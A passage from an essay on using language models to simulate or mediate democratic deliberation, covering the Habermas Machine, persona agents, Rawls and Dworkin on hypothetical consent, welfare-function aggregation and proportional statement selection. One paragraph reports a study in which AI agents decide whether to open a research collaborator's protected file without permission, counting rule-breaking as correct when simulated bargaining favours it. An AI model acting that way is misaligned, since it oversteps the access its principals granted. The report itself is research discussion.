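The council calls the result a "mandate", a strong word for a vote by 30 people. Lafont's objection applies to this panel as it would to a group using the Habermas Machine. Residents who read the summary in the third phase could influence the panel's agenda, but they didn't vote on the final expectations. The council has treated those expectations as advice, and plans to check residents' ideas for feasibility and legal problems before acting on them. The trial was fairly cheap, with a delivery budget of £31,500, excluding staff time and evaluation.

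### Changes to the design

Letting members talk to one another would most directly address the complaint that they never do. A group could discuss the machine's first statement for 20 minutes before writing critiques, or a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts and bring them to a meeting. Members would lose some privacy, and a confident speaker might sway the rest. Groups could limit both problems by still collecting opinions and votes privately.

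Where a live discussion isn't practical, Zaghouani proposes showing members where each part of a statement came from. Software would split the text into clauses and score how closely each one resembles each member's contribution. It would then regenerate the statement, leaving out each member's contribution in turn. If a clause about neutral schools disappears without the pensioner's critique, the critique probably produced it. Members could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three times a round, though people with less common views could do so more often.

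This would let the apprentice question the pensioner about the clause, if she agreed to be identified and the system let her reply. It would also expose any clause that came from no participant. But the tracing gives only a probability, and Zaghouani hasn't tested the scheme with real groups.

Two changes would stop the machine from favouring agreement for its own sake. Zaghouani would require every statement to include a line naming the group's unresolved value conflicts. The ballot could also include "no group statement", so that members could say they have not agreed. The machine's voting method can treat this option like any other candidate, so it would win if a majority preferred it to each of the drafts.

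A group could guard against wording that merely sounds acceptable by adopting Camden's rule and specifying what would count as carrying out the statement. This makes hidden disagreements easier to find, but the group could only learn from the before-and-after surveys whether members had taken in each other's reasons.

Answering the objection about who is in charge requires changes before the session starts. Members could propose questions, reject the organisers' questions, and choose how to count the votes, as the Camden panel did when it chose its threshold. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on how much weight the system should give to endorsement compared with diversity, and sign a document setting the limits. A company could then still own the model without setting the terms alone.

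None of these changes gives the group authority over people outside it. Before a council acted on a statement about the voting age, it would have to publish the statement with the reasons and dissents, and give other residents time to contest them. The decision would belong to representatives those residents can remove, or to the residents themselves in a vote.

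## What a simulated agreement can show as a hypothetical device

A simulated panel has no members who could endorse or reject anything. The same is true of Rawls's original position, where imaginary parties choose principles of justice, yet philosophers have taken it seriously for half a century. A simulation that fails as discourse might therefore still serve the same purpose as Rawls's imagined agreement, depending on what an imagined agreement can achieve.

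### Dworkin's objection

The best-known doubt about hypothetical agreements comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that when people sign a contract, their signing is itself a reason to hold them to it, even if one of them misjudged his own interests. A hypothetical contract gives no such reason, he wrote, because it is "no contract at all".

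Ronald Dworkin gave the example of two people who discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because she is about to win. The first player can tell her that she would have agreed to his rule if someone had raised it before the game, but she never did agree, so no agreement binds her. His real argument is that throwing the hand in is fair, and her hypothetical agreement adds nothing to it. Similarly, someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, doesn't have to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

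Dworkin allowed that imagined consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, this helps justify giving him one, even if the man later changes his religion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin wrote that the man lost nothing by not being asked, because he would have said yes at the time.

This does not justify relying on a simulation of the apprentice, even an accurate one, because she is conscious. A persona agent might correctly predict that she would support votes at 16 today. But if the council asked her, she could set conditions, refuse for a reason nobody had predicted, or change her mind after hearing the pensioner's argument. A doctor who gave a transfusion to a patient who was awake, relying on a prediction that he would agree, would have wronged him even if the prediction was right.

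Rawls argued that a hypothetical agreement matters because the conditions of the original position are ones that we do in fact accept, or that philosophical reflection could persuade us to accept, and the device helps us see what follows from them. Dworkin quotes this answer and similarly concludes that the device has to draw attention to some independent argument for the principles.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, gives imagined consent a larger role. She calls Dworkin's objection the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it, and argues that it doesn't apply to moral theories. Hardly anyone thinks people must consent to the rule against needlessly harming others before it binds them, so a theory that uses imagined consent to justify this rule doesn't fail just because such consent doesn't bind people the way a signature does. Stark extends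 the defence to political principles, given a certain view of how a state's legitimacy relates to its citizens' duty to obey.

Suppose a council's 50 persona agents all accept lowering the voting age as long as schools teach more about politics. On Dworkin's view, the council can't tell an objecting resident that she is bound because she would have agreed. It can only show her the agents' argument, which would be just as good if one agent had produced it. Stark's view could offer the council more, but the consent that justifies a principle comes from idealised people in idealised circumstances, so the council would have to show that its agents model such people.

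### Three things a simulation might estimate

The claim that people "would agree" to something can be about current opinion, considered opinion (what they would think after real deliberation) or acceptability (what reasonable people could accept). If 40% of a town supports letting 16-year-olds vote and a citizens' assembly would raise that to 55%, neither figure shows whether the remaining objections are good.

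Current opinion is the easiest to check because researchers can ask real people the same question at about the same time and compare the answers, as Pew Research Center did with its twins.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) states that deliberative polls are meant to discover considered opinion. Checking a simulation against considered opinion requires surveys of real people before and after they deliberate. Accuracy about current opinion would not be enough. Jang and colleagues' agents matched neither the Shin-Kori panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

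Matching the averages wouldn't be enough either. In three large deliberative polls, *Beyond Polarization* found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of just shifting together. Suppose the apprentice's support for votes at 16 falls from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale while the teacher's rises from 3 to 6. The average stays the same, so a simulation in which nobody changed their mind would match it and be wrong about both people. A forecast also has to specify which deliberation it is about, because an assembly that hears from 16-year-olds may end up with a different view from one that doesn't.

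No survey can measure acceptability. Even a correct prediction that 95% of people would accept a law doesn't show whether the other 5% have an objection that nobody can answer. Most people may also reject a fair law out of prejudice. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is fairly hopeful about using language models to think about justice, but agrees that a principle doesn't become just by being common in what people have written, however much of that writing a model has learned from.

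When researchers have no measurement of what people would agree to, they can write the correct answers themselves. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) does this to test whether models can work out what the people affected by an action would agree to. In one set of 240 cases, an AI agent faced decisions such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it couldn't contact. Models that simulated a negotiation among those affected got nearly all the answers right. Models that looked for a rule and followed it did much worse when breaking the rule would have benefited everyone. But the researchers also wrote the cases, and they counted an answer as right if ideal bargaining would lead to it, so the result shows that the models can apply this theory of agreement, not that the theory is correct.

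A simulation can do more to refute a claim of acceptability than to confirm it. If one agent in 50 points out that a registration scheme would exclude 16-year-olds with no fixed address, and people verify this and can't justify the exclusion, the claim fails even if the other 49 agents approve. If all 50 agents approve, the model may just have failed to produce the objection.

### Personas and the veil of ignorance

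The prompt for a persona agent usually contains much of what Rawls hid from his parties, such as their social status. If the profile describes a retired landlord, the agent will probably argue as the model predicts a landlord would. Rawls introduced the veil of ignorance to prevent parties from arguing from their own social position.

Persona agents keep their differences, which makes them more like participants in Habermas's discourse, but nobody with the interests they represent is present. They would also fit better into Rawls's overlapping consensus, but Rawls left that stage to real citizens.

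Neuman also considers a language model that is given no profile. Rawls tried to reach impartiality by taking identities away. A language model has no class or race of its own but has learned from the writing of people with many identities, so its judgments might offer what Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". But they might only sound impartial, because the model could be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of the educated professionals who wrote much of it, or using the language of fairness and inclusion that its developers rewarded.

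To tell these apart, Neuman proposes comparing a model's answers when it has no assigned identity, when it has one, and when the prompt says it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Some tests would use invented groups (Orins, Belans and Taves) so the model couldn't rely on what people usually say about real ones. Others would make a historically dominant group the worst off. A model that reasoned as Rawls did would favour that group, whatever sympathies it had learned from its training text.

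Even the wording of the veil of ignorance matters. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of becoming anybody, who wants the best expected result, would choose the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls thought his parties would protect the worst off instead. A prompt writer who tells the model it has an equal chance of being each person therefore favours Harsanyi's answer before the simulation begins.

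### Combining predicted ratings

Some systems use predictions of acceptance directly to choose an outcome. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe the predecessor of the Habermas Machine. It predicted how far each member of a small group would agree with each of 16 drafts, then combined the predictions into a single score with a social welfare function, a formula from economics for turning individual benefits into a measure of how well a group is doing:

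W = ((1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members, uᵢ is member i's predicted agreement, and α sets how much extra weight low ratings get. When α is 0, the score is the average, which Bakker and colleagues call Utilitarian. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest matters, which they call Rawlsian. The formula is undefined at α = 1, where the score is instead the geometric mean, the nth root of the ratings' product.

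Suppose a group of five, whose members rate drafts on a seven-point scale, is choosing between two drafts. Draft A lowers the voting age at once, and its predicted ratings are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2. Draft B proposes testing the lower age in local elections, and everyone's predicted rating is 5.

| α | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 6.00 | 5.00 | A |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 5.45 | 5.00 | A |
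| 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | B |
| No limit (minimum) | 2.00 | 5.00 | B |

The choice of function decides the outcome here, even though the predictions are the same in every row. But when Bakker and colleagues showed people statements chosen by the average, the geometric mean and the minimum, the choice made no reliable difference, and neither the average rating nor the lowest rating changed as expected. The least satisfied member rated statements chosen by the average higher than those chosen by the minimum, which was the opposite of what was expected and the only difference that chance couldn't easily explain. The researchers suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. Prediction errors may also have contributed, since they partly cancel out in an average of five predictions, but the minimum depends on a single one.

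The minimum rule doesn't let four people's enthusiasm make up for one person's strong objection, just as Rawls didn't let gains for the better off make up for losses to the worst off. But Rawls defined the worst off as the people with the fewest primary goods, such as income and opportunities, while the minimum rule treats whoever likes the text least as the worst off. The rule could therefore give a wealthy man who objects to losing a privilege priority over poorer members who are easier to please.

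The procedure also lacks Rawls's veil of ignorance, because the machine predicts from opinions that people wrote knowing who they were. Rawls's parties choose the principles, including the one that protects the worst off, whereas here the researchers choose the formula for combining ratings. Rawls also put equal basic liberties first, and no such formula guarantees them.

Another test by Bakker and colleagues gives some idea of what people lose when a system doesn't consult them. They drafted some statements without using everyone's opinion and didn't tell the group. People whose opinions were left out agreed with these statements about half a point less than the others did. They rated the statements' quality about as highly, though, so a statement can seem well written to people it doesn't represent.

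### Proportional representation for opinions

Fish, Gölz and colleagues had a different aim in *Generative Social Choice*, the 2023 paper that introduced the method of summarising opinion in several statements. They proved that their procedure would represent people in proportion to their numbers if its predictions were perfect.

Suppose five statements on the voting age are to represent 100 residents, with 20 residents assigned to each. Residents would rate, from 0 to 6, how well a statement captures their view. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, applies to any group of at least 20 residents. If they would all give a rating of 5 or higher to some statement that someone could write, even one not on a list, then at least one member must be assigned a statement that member rates 5 or higher, though the others might not be. The same holds for every other rating level.

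In each round, the procedure uses the model to find the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets them aside. This guarantees that if 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5, at least one of them is assigned a statement she rates at least 5. Suppose 20 people would all rate a statement that highly, and consider the first round in which any of them is assigned one. All 20 are still available, so the procedure could choose their statement, which has a 20th-best rating of at least 5. The statement it does choose must therefore also have a 20th-best rating of at least 5, so everyone assigned to it, including the member of the group, rates it at least 5.

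According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), this was the only such method at the time with a provable guarantee of representation. But in a test with GPT-4o, the predicted ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, though they put two different ratings in the right order 87% of the time. The 2025 follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice*, proves that the guarantee weakens by twice the error in the predicted ratings, plus an allowance for imperfect statements. If predictions could be off by up to half a point, the guarantee would be at least a full point weaker. This result requires an upper limit on the error, which the 0.93 average doesn't provide.

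Fish and colleagues also tried the method with real people in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents about abortion and used the answers to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs below "well".

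These are good results from actual ratings. But much of the success may not depend on the elaborate procedure, since 78 people gave one of the top two ratings when GPT-4o simply wrote five statements from the same answers. The trial also tested how well the list described current opinion. Someone who says a statement captures her view on abortion hasn't accepted any of the other four statements or a law.

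For important decisions, the researchers propose to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and would adopt the model's list only if no participant's statement showed that the list had neglected a large enough group. If the list failed this test, they could replace it with one that passed. The predictions would save participants work, but the participants would make the final decision.

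### Real people behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, kept the veil but used people instead of predictions. They recruited 2,508 participants for five studies based on a tree-harvesting game. Participants were placed in groups of four, with fields ranging from sparse to dense. Each chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before they knew which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

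In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst off. The exception was a study that labelled the principles only "A" and "B" and showed their consequences in charts, so the result may depend on describing the principles in words. When participants explained their choices, references to fairness predicted what they had chosen much better than their attitudes to risk did. Rawls's parties, by contrast, are only protecting themselves.

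The researchers then lifted the veil, gave each participant a new field, and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. A persona agent can't provide a person who chose impartially, learned what they stood to lose, and still accepted the choice. The other 34% of the veil group withdrew their acceptance, which nobody can do in a simulated agreement.

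The experiment was still far from Rawls's original position. The veil hid only each participant's field in a game, not their sex, wealth or beliefs. Participants chose between two principles, with up to £1.50 at stake. The other three members of each group were computer programs, although the researchers told participants this in only one of the studies. Everyone also chose alone, so the experiment was not a discourse. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence can inform the question of which principles are right but can't settle it.

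### Forecasts that people can overturn

Real deliberation is slow and expensive, and no town could hold an assembly on every decision. Levine and colleagues point out that people already use substitutes, such as following rules or imagining what others would say. A town with a 10 p.m. noise limit, for example, doesn't hold a new debate before every party. The researchers propose that AI systems also follow rules in ordinary cases, and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They would keep actual bargaining, which they consider especially important for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. They also suggest that AI debaters could represent different interests and a human committee could accept or reject the result.

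At its best, a simulation used this way is a forecast that people can reject. A council could simulate reactions to ten versions of a voting-age proposal, fix the obvious problems, and bring the best two or three to a meeting of residents. The residents would spend their limited time on better proposals, and could still reject them all. This fits Habermas's conditions for simulated discourse. It also avoids Dworkin's objection, because nobody has to obey a rule on the grounds that they would have agreed to it.

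The danger is that the council never holds the meeting. Once it has a report predicting that 80% of residents would agree, asking them looks like paying for an answer it already has, and more accurate forecasts make the expense harder to defend. Levine and colleagues' formula shows how this could happen. It measures the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying everyone's gains together, then subtracts the cost of the method used to find the arrangement. Asking people is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the arrangement by more than it costs. Unless somebody counts having a say as one of the gains, the formula gives it no value, and simulation will score better more often as it gets cheaper.

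*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues against using language models to automate the parts of democracy that matter for more than their results. It recommends keeping them well away from formal decisions but using them to strengthen the wider public debate. The council's forecast is acceptable by that standard as long as residents actually meet. If they don't, the forecast is being used as the decision instead of as preparation for it.

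Skipping the meeting would also make it impossible to check the forecasts. Researchers needed the results of South Korea's real Shin-Kori poll to tell that simulations of it were wrong. Even when residents meet, they won't see the proposals the simulation eliminated, just as members of a Habermas Machine group never see the drafts that lose the simulated election.

A council could guard against this by setting the date and budget for the meeting before it runs the simulation. If it had to act on a forecast in an emergency, it could make the resulting rule expire unless residents confirmed it. It could also give a real assembly a few randomly chosen proposals that the simulation had ruled out, to find out whether residents would have wanted any of them.
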